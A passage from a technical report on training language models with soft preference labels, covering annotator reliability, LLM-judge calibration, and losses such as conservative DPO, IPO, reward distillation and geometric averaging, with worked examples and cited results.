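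For a small example, suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and both answers are equally likely to be better beforehand. The first votes for y₁ and the other two for y₂. The odds in favour of y₁ are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

so y₁ is the better answer with probability 0.8, despite losing the vote.

That 0.8 is the probability that y₁ is truly better. It doesn't measure how many people prefer y₁, so it is not a soft label in the sense used so far. In the running example, if all ten annotators are right 70% of the time, a vote of seven to three gives odds of (0.7/0.3)⁴, or a probability of 0.97. With 70 votes out of 100, the probability would be practically 1. If the three dissenters simply wanted the physics, the model treats a lasting difference in taste as error and gives a probability of 0.97 that they were wrong.

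Huang and colleagues applied the model to MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in 2026. They allowed three true labels (a win for either answer, or a tie) and defined reliability as the average of the matrix's diagonal, which holds the probabilities of recording each true label correctly. Reliability averaged 0.646 across MultiPref's 227 annotators. Most of those below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs, so their low scores may reflect a lack of data. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so they grouped its annotations by position in each pair's list, treating all the first annotations as one person's and all the second as another's. The resulting scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699 and don't measure any real person's reliability.

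For each pair, their method trains on the most probable of the three possible labels instead of the estimated probabilities, and discards the pair if that label is a tie. The reliability model labels 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties, compared with 12% in each dataset when the votes are simply pooled. The method weights each remaining pair according to how much the annotators who picked a side agree, with reliable annotators counting for more. The weighting is mild. When its scaling coefficient is 1, an evenly split pair has a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous pair has 0.88.

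They tested this on two small open models, using the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both, a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures below are adjusted for answer length because judges tend to favour long answers.

| Model and dataset | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, with reliability | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, with reliability |
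|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | 50.8% | 52.0% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 28.8% | 31.8% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 44.3% | 46.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Results improved in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them significantly, when two other losses and AlpacaEval's unadjusted win rate are included. The four that got worse all used Qwen. Most of the gain came from the inferred labels. For Llama on MultiPref, the AlpacaEval figure was 37.5% with the inferred labels and no weights, and 35.8% with the weights and ordinary labels.

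It is less clear whether knowing who is reliable caused the gain, because the method also discards many more close pairs. Huang and colleagues tried a simpler filter that removed the pairs whose annotators reported the least confidence. It raised Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the gain of the full method, but raised AlpacaEval only from 35.6% to 36.1%. Removing the same number of pairs with each method would better show what caused the gain. A direct test against the smoothed vote share would also help, but they did not run one.

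When each pair has only one vote, an annotator can't be compared with the majority. Cai and Li instead show each chatbot user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If fully attentive users choose the stronger model's answer with probability μ = 0.7, a user who chooses it 60% of the time has an estimated attentiveness η of 0.5, halfway between random choice and full attention. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen expert labels, estimating the distribution of attentiveness across users by expectation-maximisation, and keeping only the labels of attentive users.

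The signal is weak for any one user. After 25 votes, the user's rate has a standard error of about 0.1, which translates to a standard error of 0.5 in η, half its range. The analysis also assumes that μ is the same for everyone, so a user who really likes the weaker model's style will look careless.

### Graded answers

Many annotation forms ask how much better the winner is, but developers often throw the answer away. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta collected four grades of preference for Llama 3, then treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded the rest.

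Liu and colleagues propose turning the grades into numbers. On a five-point scale, "better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. They use these numbers directly as soft labels in the cross-entropy loss, even with one annotator per pair. They prove that, when their assumption holds, finer grades make a reward model less prone to fitting noise than binary labels do. Finer grades also produced more accurate reward models in their experiments.

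The assumption is that the average grade across the population equals the probability that a random person prefers y₁, but this can fail. If everyone agrees that y₁ is slightly better, the average grade is 0.75 but the vote share is 1. If seven annotators call the short answer about the sky slightly better and three call it slightly worse, the average grade is 0.6, while a forced choice would give a vote share of 0.7.

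Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators in the instructions that "slightly better" means 75% of the population prefers the answer. This gives the number a definite meaning, but it also changes the task from stating a preference to guessing other people's, and an annotator with unusual tastes may be bad at that.

If some pairs have several annotators, the developer can measure the mapping from ratings to soft labels instead of assuming it. For all cases in which one annotator said "slightly better", the developer can count how often the pair's other annotators preferred the same answer. If they did so 62% of the time, "slightly better" should become 0.62. The same applies to ratings of single answers. The formula σ((score₁ − score₂)/c) turns a one-point lead into 0.73 when c = 1 and 0.62 when c = 2, and the developer can find the right c only from data on how people vote.

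### Language models as judges

Human votes are expensive, so many soft labels come from a language model. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* describes the usual recipe. The judge reads the prompt, the two answers and an unfinished sentence such as "The more preferable output is:". The developer then reads off the log-probabilities, s₁ and s₂, that the judge assigns to "(1)" and "(2)" as the next token, and calculates

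p̂ = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

If the judge gives "(1)" a probability of 0.6 and "(2)" 0.15, with the rest on other tokens, then p̂ = 0.8.

Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the recipe repeats the comparison with the answers swapped and averages the two estimates for y₁. If the first estimate is 0.8 and the second is 0.6, the label is 0.7. Averaging removes the position bias, but it can produce a misleading 0.5. A judge that always picks the first answer gives y₁ a probability near 1 in one order and near 0 in the other, which averages to about the same label as an evenly split vote. When Li and colleagues swapped the order, Gemma-2-9B kept its verdict on 80% of pairs and Qwen-2.5-7B on only 65%. Storing both estimates lets the developer find the pairs on which they conflict.

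The practice goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers and used its probabilities as training targets. When the model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clamped them to between 0.4 and 0.6. *RLAIF* (2023), by Lee and colleagues at Google, trained reward models on soft labels from a judge's token probabilities, averaged over both orders of the answers. According to Wang, Zhang and Choi, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), *RLAIF* did not compare these soft labels with labels taken from the judge's written verdicts.

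Extreme probabilities are still the main problem. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* found that most labels from Google's PaLM 2-L for the original pairs in popular preference datasets lay between 0.95 and 1. The experiments needed more varied labels, so the team built new pairs with more evenly matched answers.

One reason a model judge's probabilities can understate its uncertainty is that it reasons before giving a verdict. Once the judge has written that the first answer is more accurate, the next token is almost settled, and its probability no longer reflects the initial uncertainty. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of GPT-4o's judgements when it ranked pairs from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. The average standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Even 0.065 is small, because a single two-way choice with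 that standard deviation puts a probability of about 0.996 on one answer.

In Li and colleagues' tests, the share of verdicts across 30 sampled chains of reasoning was slightly further from the target votes than the plain token probabilities were, even though sampling should restore some of the uncertainty. The deeper cause is that nothing in a judge's training ties its token probability to a share of people. A judge can correctly assign a probability near 1 to the claim that most people prefer y₁, while the right label may be only 0.7.

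### Calibrating a judge against human votes

A judge is calibrated if, among all the pairs to which it assigns 0.7, people choose the first answer 70% of the time. Judges' raw probabilities are not calibrated, but they contain information about human votes that a verdict alone lacks. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with several human votes per pair. The squared error against the average vote was 0.145 when they used only the most likely score for each answer and 0.097 when they used the whole distribution of scores. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) likewise found that model probabilities in text classification were closer to human vote shares than hard labels were in all six comparisons.

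The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the judge's log-odds by a constant T:

p̂ = σ((s₁ − s₂) / T)

A T above 1 pulls every label towards 0.5 without changing which answer is ahead.

| Judge's raw probability | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

This keeps a raw 0.98 distinct from a raw 0.90, whereas clamping would set both to 0.6. To choose T, the developer collects human votes on a few hundred pairs and takes the value that makes those votes most probable.

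The soft labels depend heavily on whether T is fitted to individual votes or to majority verdicts. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.98 on a group of pairs, and its choice matches the majority on 95% of them but only 75% of individual votes. Fitting to the majority gives T = 1.3 and labels of 0.95, while fitting to the votes gives T = 3.5 and labels of 0.75. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) found a similar gap on language inference examples with 100 human judgements each, where the temperature fitted to vote shares was about 2.2 to 3.5 times the one fitted to hard labels. The models were small, older classifiers, but the arithmetic applies to any judge. The calibration pairs don't need many votes each, because a single vote per pair from a randomly chosen annotator, unlike a majority verdict, gives the right T on average.

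In Li and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut the mean squared error of token probabilities from 0.116 to 0.084 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.178 to 0.117 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Gemma's calibrated labels still typically differed from the ten-vote share by 0.29 (the square root of 0.084), and chance in the ten votes explains only a small part of that gap. A gap of 0.29 is larger than the standard error of a share estimated from four human votes that split three to one, though the votes here came from Gemini personas. Training the models themselves to predict the votes gave a mean squared error of 0.076 for Gemma, only a little better than temperature scaling, and 0.089 for Qwen, a larger improvement.

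Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, compared model judges with individual human ratings on 14 benchmarks, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for completely different ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance was 0.565 raw, 0.476 after temperature scaling, 0.377 with the best method that adjusts only the judge's output, and 0.352 with a method that adjusts its internal activations. The benchmark closest to this report's subject, graded preferences between pieces of code in HelpSteer3, was among the hardest, with distances of 0.641 raw, 0.608 after temperature scaling and 0.546 with the internal adjustment. Even a perfect judge would not reach zero, because a few human ratings only roughly approximate the underlying distribution, but the judge's labels remained far from the human ones.

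Those judges are small by the standards of late 2026. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) studied ratings of single answers and included GPT-5 and Kimi K3, a large open model, as judges. Of 17 calibration methods, 14 gave significantly better scores than the raw judge, but the correlation between the judges' ranking of answers and the human ranking stayed at 0.494. Most such methods can only stretch or squeeze the scale, so if a judge scores the wrong answer higher, calibration lowers its confidence without correcting the order.

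Temperature scaling is also limited because it treats both sides of 0.5 alike. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that it could not correct lopsided errors when several judges' votes were combined, and recommends Platt scaling as a fallback when calibration data are scarce. Platt scaling adds a constant to the log-odds as well as rescaling them. When pairs are in arbitrary order, this constant can only correct a bias towards the first or second answer. A judge that overrates long answers needs a term for the difference in length, which the developer can fit on the same human votes.

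More flexible methods can also make the estimates worse. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), isotonic regression, which fits any rising curve from raw to corrected probabilities, brought GPT, Claude and Llama models closer to human emotion labels but made Qwen3-8B worse. Testing a correction on human votes that were not used to fit it will show whether it helped.

Labels can be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong for every pair. This happens if half the pairs labelled 0.7 have a true split of 100 to 0 and the other half 40 to 60, because the average is 70 to 30. If a pair also has a few human votes, the judge's label can replace the uniform prior. For example, if a calibrated label gives one response 0.6 and counts as four imaginary votes, and all four real votes are for that response, the estimate is (4 + 2.4)/8 = 0.8. Each additional human vote reduces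 the judge's influence.

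## Losses that fit the model to the soft label

The most direct way to train on a soft label is to make it the target of a cross-entropy loss, as Christiano and colleagues did for their reward model. In DPO the predicted preference comes from the policy itself, so the loss for a pair is

−p̂ log σ(m) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−m)

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed this loss, called conservative DPO, in a 2023 note to protect against wrongly recorded winners. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* writes the loss with a separate label for each pair.

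The first term is the ordinary DPO loss for a win by y₁. The second is the DPO loss for a win by y₂, because swapping the answers reverses the sign of m.

When m rises slightly, log σ(m) changes at the rate 1 − q and log σ(−m) at the rate −q. The slope of the loss is therefore

−p̂(1 − q) + (1 − p̂)q = q − p̂

and the gradient weight is p̂ − q. DPO's weight was 1 − q, so the only change is that p̂ replaces the 1. The weight is zero when q = p̂, which happens at

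m = log(p̂ / (1 − p̂))

This is the log-odds of the soft label. It is the only minimum, because the slope q − p̂ always increases with m.

For the running example, the solution is m = 0.847, or h = 8.47 at β = 0.1.

| Margin m | Log-ratio difference h | Predicted preference q | Weight with a hard label, 1 − q | Weight with p̂ = 0.7, 0.7 − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
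| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.847 | 8.47 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.293 |

Past the solution, the weight is negative and the update lowers y₁ relative to y₂. This pair would now barely change the partly trained policy from the earlier example, which has h = 8 and q = 0.69, while DPO would keep raising y₁ relative to y₂ with a weight of 0.31.

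At h = 8.47, the policy has raised the odds of y₁ against y₂ by a factor of about 4,800, the same as in the derivation of DPO. The soft label makes the implied reward match the vote, but β still determines how far that reward moves the policy.

The minimum loss on a soft label between 0 and 1 is above zero. For p̂ = 0.7, the loss starts at 0.693 and can fall no lower than 0.611. The difference between the loss and this minimum is the KL divergence between p̂ and q. A developer who compares datasets by training loss should subtract the minimum first, because close pairs have a higher minimum and can make a model look badly trained.

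A label of 0.5 gives a target of m = 0. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* criticises this because the loss then balances the likelihoods of two equally good answers for no benefit. More precisely, the loss pulls the policy back to the reference model's likelihood ratio. If the reference log-probabilities of y₁ and y₂ are −120 and −115, that ratio makes y₂ about 148 times as likely as y₁. It is debatable whether an evenly split pair should pull the policy anywhere. The same paper found that conservative DPO had poor win rates when most labels were moderate.

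Like a hard label, a soft label constrains only the gap between the two log-probabilities, so both answers can still become less probable. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with β = 1 and a label of 10/11, where the reference model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. The label's odds are 10 to 1 and the reference model already favours y₁ by 2 to 1, so the policy should favour y₁ by 20 to 1. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 fit the label perfectly, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005. In the second case, the preferred answer is twenty times less probable than before, and nearly all of the two answers' original probability has moved to other answers.

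The proposed remedy penalises any change in the sum of the two log-probabilities. If the sum stays constant, the running pair's 8.47 splits evenly, with y₁ rising and y₂ falling by about 4.24 each. Adding the penalty to the ordinary DPO loss improved MT-Bench scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

### One smoothing value or a label for each pair

Mitchell's version gives every recorded winner the same label, 1 − ε. This is label smoothing, a standard technique in classification. With ε = 0.1, every pair has the target m = 2.20, or h = 22. This removes the infinite target without requiring extra votes.

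But a single value for all pairs doesn't show which pairs are ambiguous. The seven-to-three pair about the sky gets the same target as a pair with a ten-to-zero vote. Separate labels, smoothed with one imaginary vote for each answer, would give targets of h = 6.9 for the first pair and h = 24 for the second.

Asadi and colleagues also cover the case where each answer has a score, such as a rating. The label is then σ(score₁ − score₂), which some published methods use directly. This is the earlier formula for ratings with c fixed at 1 instead of fitted to people's votes.

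The two kinds of smoothing can also stack up by accident. Applying a uniform ε to a label that already reflects the votes changes it to

ε + (1 − 2ε)p̂

With uniform smoothing at ε = 0.1, a label of 0.7 becomes 0.66 and the target h falls from 8.47 to 6.6. A developer who has estimated a label for each pair should normally turn this smoothing off.

### Separate votes and the majority vote

Keeping every vote as its own hard-labelled comparison produces the same loss as a soft label. Suppose k of M annotators choose y₁. Each of those votes contributes −log σ(m), and each of the other M − k contributes −log σ(−m). The average is

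(k/M)(−log σ(m)) + ((M − k)/M)(−log σ(−m))

which is the soft loss with p̂ = k/M. The two are equal at every value of m, so their gradients and solutions are equal too.

If each vote is stored as a separate record, a pair with ten votes has ten times the influence of a pair with one vote, whereas soft labels give each pair the same influence. Multiplying each pair's soft loss by its number of votes gives the same weighting as separate records.

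Training on the majority verdict is not equivalent. Since log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m, the soft loss can be rewritten as

−log σ(m) + (1 − p̂)m

The first part is the loss for a majority verdict in favour of y₁. The second is a penalty on the margin, proportional to the share of people who disagreed, and equals 0.3m in the running example. This penalty stops the margin from growing without limit, and it is absent when the model is trained on a majority label.

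### Drawing votes at random

A developer can also keep the votes and draw one at random each time a pair comes up in training. The average update is unchanged, but individual updates are noisy. A drawn vote has a weight of 1 − q with probability p̂ and −q otherwise, so the mean is p̂ − q and the variance is p̂(1 − p̂). For the running pair, the standard deviation is 0.46, more than twice the mean weight at the start of training. When the policy reaches q = 0.7, each draw still has a weight of either 0.3 or −0.7.

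In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove the same result for any number of classes. They then tested whether the noise matters, using image classification rather than preference data. They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into one of ten categories by about 50 people. They trained a network for 200 passes and measured its cross-entropy (lower is better) against the human votes on held-out images.

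| Training labels | Cross-entropy against human votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 86.9% |
| One vote drawn at random per pass | 0.505 | 87.0% |
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% |
| One smoothing value for all images | 0.626 | 85.9% |

Soft labels and drawn votes did equally well, as the mathematics predicts. Uniform smoothing recovered less than half of what majority voting had lost.

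With few votes per image, hard labels may work better than soft labels. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh cut the data to five simulated votes per image, soft labels scored 0.586 (lower is better), hard labels drawn at random from the votes scored 0.560, and hard labels that cycled through the five votes in a fixed order scored 0.565. Hard labels did better in all 12 comparisons of this kind, but with only five runs each, no difference was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. It is unclear why hard labels would help, but random noise alone is a poor explanation because the fixed-order version also did better.

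The result depends on drawing new votes often. Drawing a new vote on every pass gave 0.503, but keeping each vote for 50 passes gave 0.669, because the network had time to learn votes that went against the majority by chance. Preference training often makes only one or two passes over the data, so it would use only one or two of a pair's ten votes. A soft label uses all ten from the first pass, so it is the safer choice for language models until someone runs the same test on them.

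In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared soft labels with majority verdicts but did not test drawn votes. They too studied only classification, training a small classifier on top of a frozen model. They used three datasets: ChaosNLI (inference between sentences, 100 annotators per example), POPQUORN (politeness, about seven per example) and a hard subset of CIFAR-10H (about 50 per example).

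| Dataset | KL from human votes, majority | KL from human votes, soft | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H, hard subset | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

The paper gives the average reduction in KL divergence as 32%, but the reductions on the three datasets come to 13%, 16% and 32%. All three reductions are significant, but the only significant accuracy gain is on ChaosNLI.

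Singh and colleagues also measured how closely a model's uncertainty tracked annotator disagreement across examples. On ChaosNLI, the correlation rose from 0.13 with majority labels to 0.28 with soft labels, a real improvement but still a weak correlation. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that reward models trained on all the votes barely recognised divisive pairs. The loss sets the right target for the training pairs, but the model still has to learn which new pairs are ambiguous.

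### Smoothing when each pair has one vote

Neither a vote share nor repeated draws will help if a pair has only one vote. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, asked how much to smooth it. Suppose people choose y₁ with true probability p, and training gives the recorded winner a label of 1 − α. With α = 0, the update is right on average but noisy. With α = 0.5, it has no noise, since the label is 0.5 whoever wins, but it is biased. Huang and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of a single update is smallest at

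α = 2p − 2p²

In the running example, α = 0.42, which is also the probability that two randomly chosen annotators disagree. The recorded winner would get a label of only 0.58.

The errors for p = 0.7 show a limitation of the theorem. The mean squared error in the gradient weight is 0.21 without smoothing and 0.034 at α = 0.42, but it is only 0.04 at α = 0.5, where the label ignores the vote completely. Noise also tends to cancel over many pairs and steps, but the bias from smoothing remains. Over repeated votes, α = 0.42 gives y₁ an average label of 0.53, so the policy would settle at h = 1.3 instead of 8.47. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is hard to extend to larger batches, where much of the noise averages out.

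They also measured error as the chance that an update is not exactly right. The best α is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 0.3 here. In simulated logistic regression, this rule gave a lower average test loss than either the squared-error rule or no smoothing. Both rules assume that p is known, but a developer who knows p could just use it as the label.

Their practical method, confidence-aware label smoothing (CALS), estimates α during training. It groups pairs by how far the policy's predicted preference is from 0.5, then counts how often the recorded winner in each group differs from the policy's predicted winner. If they differ on 30% of a group's pairs, the recorded winners in that group get a label of 0.7. The counts start from a chosen prior value. They add almost no computation because they use predictions that training already makes.

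CALS settles on a milder prediction than the vote. For p above 0.5, the solution is

q = 1 − 2p + 2p²

which is 0.58 for the running example, or h = 3.2. If the policy correctly favours y₁, then 70% of recorded votes give y₁ a label of 0.7 and the other 30% give it 0.3, and 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The votes already contain the disagreement, and the smoothing then counts it a second time.

Huang and colleagues compared CALS with DPO that used the matching uniform smoothing value, on two open models of 7 and 15 billion parameters. CALS had the higher win rate on both models, whether the judge was GPT-4 or the reward model ArmoRM. On the smaller model the result held at three starting values. The runs made only one or two passes over the data. With more passes, the policy would begin to memorise the recorded winners, so the counted errors would shrink and the smoothing would fade when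 it was most needed. The experiments don't show how CALS compares with labels based on several votes.

### IPO and its soft form

Cross-entropy has no finite target at p̂ = 1, and the target rises steeply as p̂ approaches 1. At β = 0.1, changing a label from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the target h from 29 to 46. Labels from model judges often fall in this range, where small errors in the label cause large differences in the policy.

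Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to what RLHF and DPO reward. They write both as cases of one objective:

maximise: average Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer from the policy, y′ is the answer it is compared with, drawn from a fixed distribution, and Ψ is a function that turns the probability of winning into a reward. If Bradley-Terry holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to setting Ψ to the log-odds. The log-odds have no upper limit, so near-certain preferences can override the KL penalty. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability itself as the reward, which can never exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect.

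A case with two answers shows what IPO aims at. Suppose the reference model writes y₁ and y₂ half the time each, opponents come from the same distribution, and people choose y₁ with probability p. Against a random opponent, y₁ meets itself half the time, for an even chance, and y₂ the other half. It therefore wins with probability ¼ + p/2, and y₂ with probability ¼ + (1 − p)/2. The difference in reward is p − ½. The best policy has an h equal to the difference in reward divided by β, so

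h = (2p − 1) / (2β)

If y₁ always wins, h = 5 at β = 0.1 and the policy generates y₁ 99.3% of the time. At β = 1, it generates y₁ 62% of the time. With DPO, it would end at 100% in both cases.

For a recorded win by y₁, the IPO loss is the squared distance from that limit:

(h − 1/(2β))²

Votes and soft labels are equivalent here as well. A vote for y₁ has the target 1/(2β) and a vote for y₂ the target −1/(2β). An average of squared distances is smallest at the average of the targets, so the votes together have the same gradient as the soft loss

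(h − (2p̂ − 1)/(2β))²

At β = 0.1 the two kinds of target compare as follows.

| Soft label p̂ | Target h, soft cross-entropy | Target h, soft IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 8.47 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 1 | infinite | 5 |

Much of the gap at 0.7 comes from using the same β for both losses. Near p̂ = 0.5 the cross-entropy target is four times the IPO target, so IPO with β = 0.025 would be a fairer match, with targets of 8 for a label of 0.7, 19.6 for 0.99 and 20 for 1. A developer who switches from one loss to the other therefore has to tune β again. The important difference is that the IPO target rises linearly with the label, so a step from 0.9 to 1 raises it as much as a step from 0.5 to 0.6.

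With IPO, q can no longer be read directly as a share of people. When p̂ = 0.7, the target margin is 0.2 and q is 0.55, and no label can bring q above 0.62.

That ceiling also helps to explain how IPO behaves on ordinary hard labels. As *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, IPO sets the same target margin of ½ for every recorded win, so it pushes pairs with a smaller true margin too far and holds back pairs with a larger one. Asadi and colleagues express this target as a label, describing hard-label IPO as a squared error on the log-odds in which every recorded winner has the label σ(½), or 0.62. They conclude that the squared loss is not what protects the KL penalty, and that cross-entropy with any label below 1 would protect it too. This is right, but the protection then depends on the label staying below 1. If a vote is unanimous and the label is not smoothed, cross-entropy still pushes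 the margin towards infinity, while soft IPO stops at 5.

IPO's targets can conflict when pairs share answers. In one simulation by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, answer a beats b and c, and b beats c, with one vote on each pair. At β = 0.1, the target lead is 5 for every pair. These targets can't all be met, because a's lead over c is the sum of a's lead over b and b's lead over c. Minimizing the squared loss gives leads of 3.3 for a over b, 3.3 for b over c, and 6.7 for a over c. If Bradley-Terry held, the preference log-odds would add up exactly, so using them as targets would avoid this conflict. However, DPO put all its probability on a at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large.

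Some papers include β in h, which makes the IPO formula easy to get wrong. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* defines h as the difference in rewards, which is m in the notation used here, but keeps the target (2p̂ − 1)/(2β). If the formula is taken literally, a label of 0.7 at β = 0.1 requires m = 2, or a log-ratio difference of 20 instead of 2. Before using an IPO implementation, a developer should check that it compares 1/(2β) with a difference of log-ratios that has not been multiplied by β.

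### Fitting differences in reward

The soft label can also come from a reward model that the developer has trained on the same preference data. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, make the policy's margin match the difference between the reward model's two scores:

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m)²

If the scores for the answers about the sky are 2.10 and 1.25, the target is m = 0.85. The difference in scores is the log-odds of the reward model's predicted preference, so soft cross-entropy with that prediction as its label would have the same target. Setting the difference to ½ for every pair gives IPO.

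The two losses have the same solution but weight errors differently during training. Suppose the policy predicts 0.5 on a pair with a label of 0.7, and 0.95 on a pair with a label of 0.99. Cross-entropy gives the first pair a weight of 0.2 and the second 0.04. The squared loss gives them 1.7 and 3.3, so it puts more weight on the pair whose prediction is already closer to its label. This is harmless if the reward model's extreme scores are accurate, but reward models are often overconfident, and the squared loss makes the policy copy that overconfidence.

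Distillation has practical advantages over training on the votes directly. The developer can regularise the reward model or stop its training early, which keeps its scores finite. The reward model can also score pairs that no person has compared, and it can do this once, before policy training starts. Fisch and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently diverse set of pairs, minimising the distillation loss gives the same policy as the original RLHF objective with that reward model.

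Because the policy inherits the reward model's mistakes, they also developed a pessimistic version that uses several plausible reward models. Its loss measures the policy's distance from whichever reward model it fits best, so the policy has to agree with at least one of them. The loss also adds a KL penalty for giving low probability to answers that the reference model would write, which keeps the policy close to that model.

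They tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, deliberately biasing the training data towards long or short ones. First they trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences and used it to relabel every pair, so that they could score the policies by the same standard. The longer summary won in 61% of the relabelled pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time, and trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on each.

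When the longer summary was preferred in at most half of the comparisons, all the distillation methods achieved significantly higher oracle reward than DPO and IPO, and distilling several reward models generally worked best. When it was preferred in more than 60% of them, distilling a single reward model worked best and again outperformed DPO and IPO. DPO with the KL penalty but no distillation did no better than the distilled versions, which suggests that the reward model's targets mattered more than the penalty. On unbiased preference data, Fisch and colleagues report that their methods performed similarly to earlier ones.

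The version with several reward models worked in large part because Fisch and colleagues trained the five models on subsets with different length biases, so at least one was likely to be free of the bias in the full training set. When the data favoured short summaries, the policy often agreed most with a reward model trained to favour long ones. An ensemble built from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. A developer would therefore need to suspect the relevant bias before building the ensemble.

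The experiment covers one task and one kind of bias, and DPO and IPO both used hard labels. Part of the gain may come from having a graded target for each pair, which conservative DPO would also have if it used the reward model's predictions as labels. Comparing conservative DPO with the squared-error loss on the same predictions would show how much the squared error contributes.

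## Losses that weight or space pairs by the strength of preference

Conservative DPO and soft IPO use the label to set the margin at which a pair stops changing the policy. Other losses set no such stopping point for most pairs. They use a soft label, or a grade such as "much better", so that clear preferences count for more than close ones.

### Geometric averaging

Hiroki Furuta and colleagues proposed a loss of this kind for soft labels in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*. Furuta and colleagues replace DPO's winner and loser with two blends of the answers:

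winner: π(y₁|x)^p̂ × π(y₂|x)^(1−p̂)

loser: π(y₁|x)^(1−p̂) × π(y₂|x)^p̂

Each blend is a weighted geometric average, so its logarithm is a weighted average of the log-probabilities. With p̂ = 1 the blends are y₁ and y₂, and with p̂ = 0.5 they are identical. The method blends the reference model's likelihoods in the same way. Each blend also needs a constant to make it a probability distribution, but the paper treats these constants as fixed and drops them.

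Let a be log[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] and b the same quantity for y₂, so that h = a − b. After blending, the difference between winner and loser is

[p̂a + (1 − p̂)b] − [(1 − p̂)a + p̂b] = (2p̂ − 1)h

Putting this in place of h in the DPO loss gives

−log σ((2p̂ − 1)m)

and the gradient weight is

(2p̂ − 1) × [1 − σ((2p̂ − 1)m)]

In the running example, 2p̂ − 1 is 0.4, and the weights compare as follows.

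| Margin m | DPO, hard label | Conservative DPO, p̂ = 0.7 | Geometric DPO, p̂ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.847 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.29 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | −0.30 | 0.007 |

At the start of training, when the margin m is 0, the geometric and conservative weights both equal p̂ − ½. As the margin grows, conservative DPO stops increasing it at the log-odds of the label and reduces it if it goes higher, while the geometric loss keeps raising y₁ relative to y₂.

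A label of exactly 0.5 makes the factor 2p̂ − 1 zero, so an evenly split pair never changes the policy. Conservative DPO would pull m for such a pair back to 0 if training on other pairs had moved it. Any label above 0.5, even 0.51, gives m no finite target under the geometric loss.

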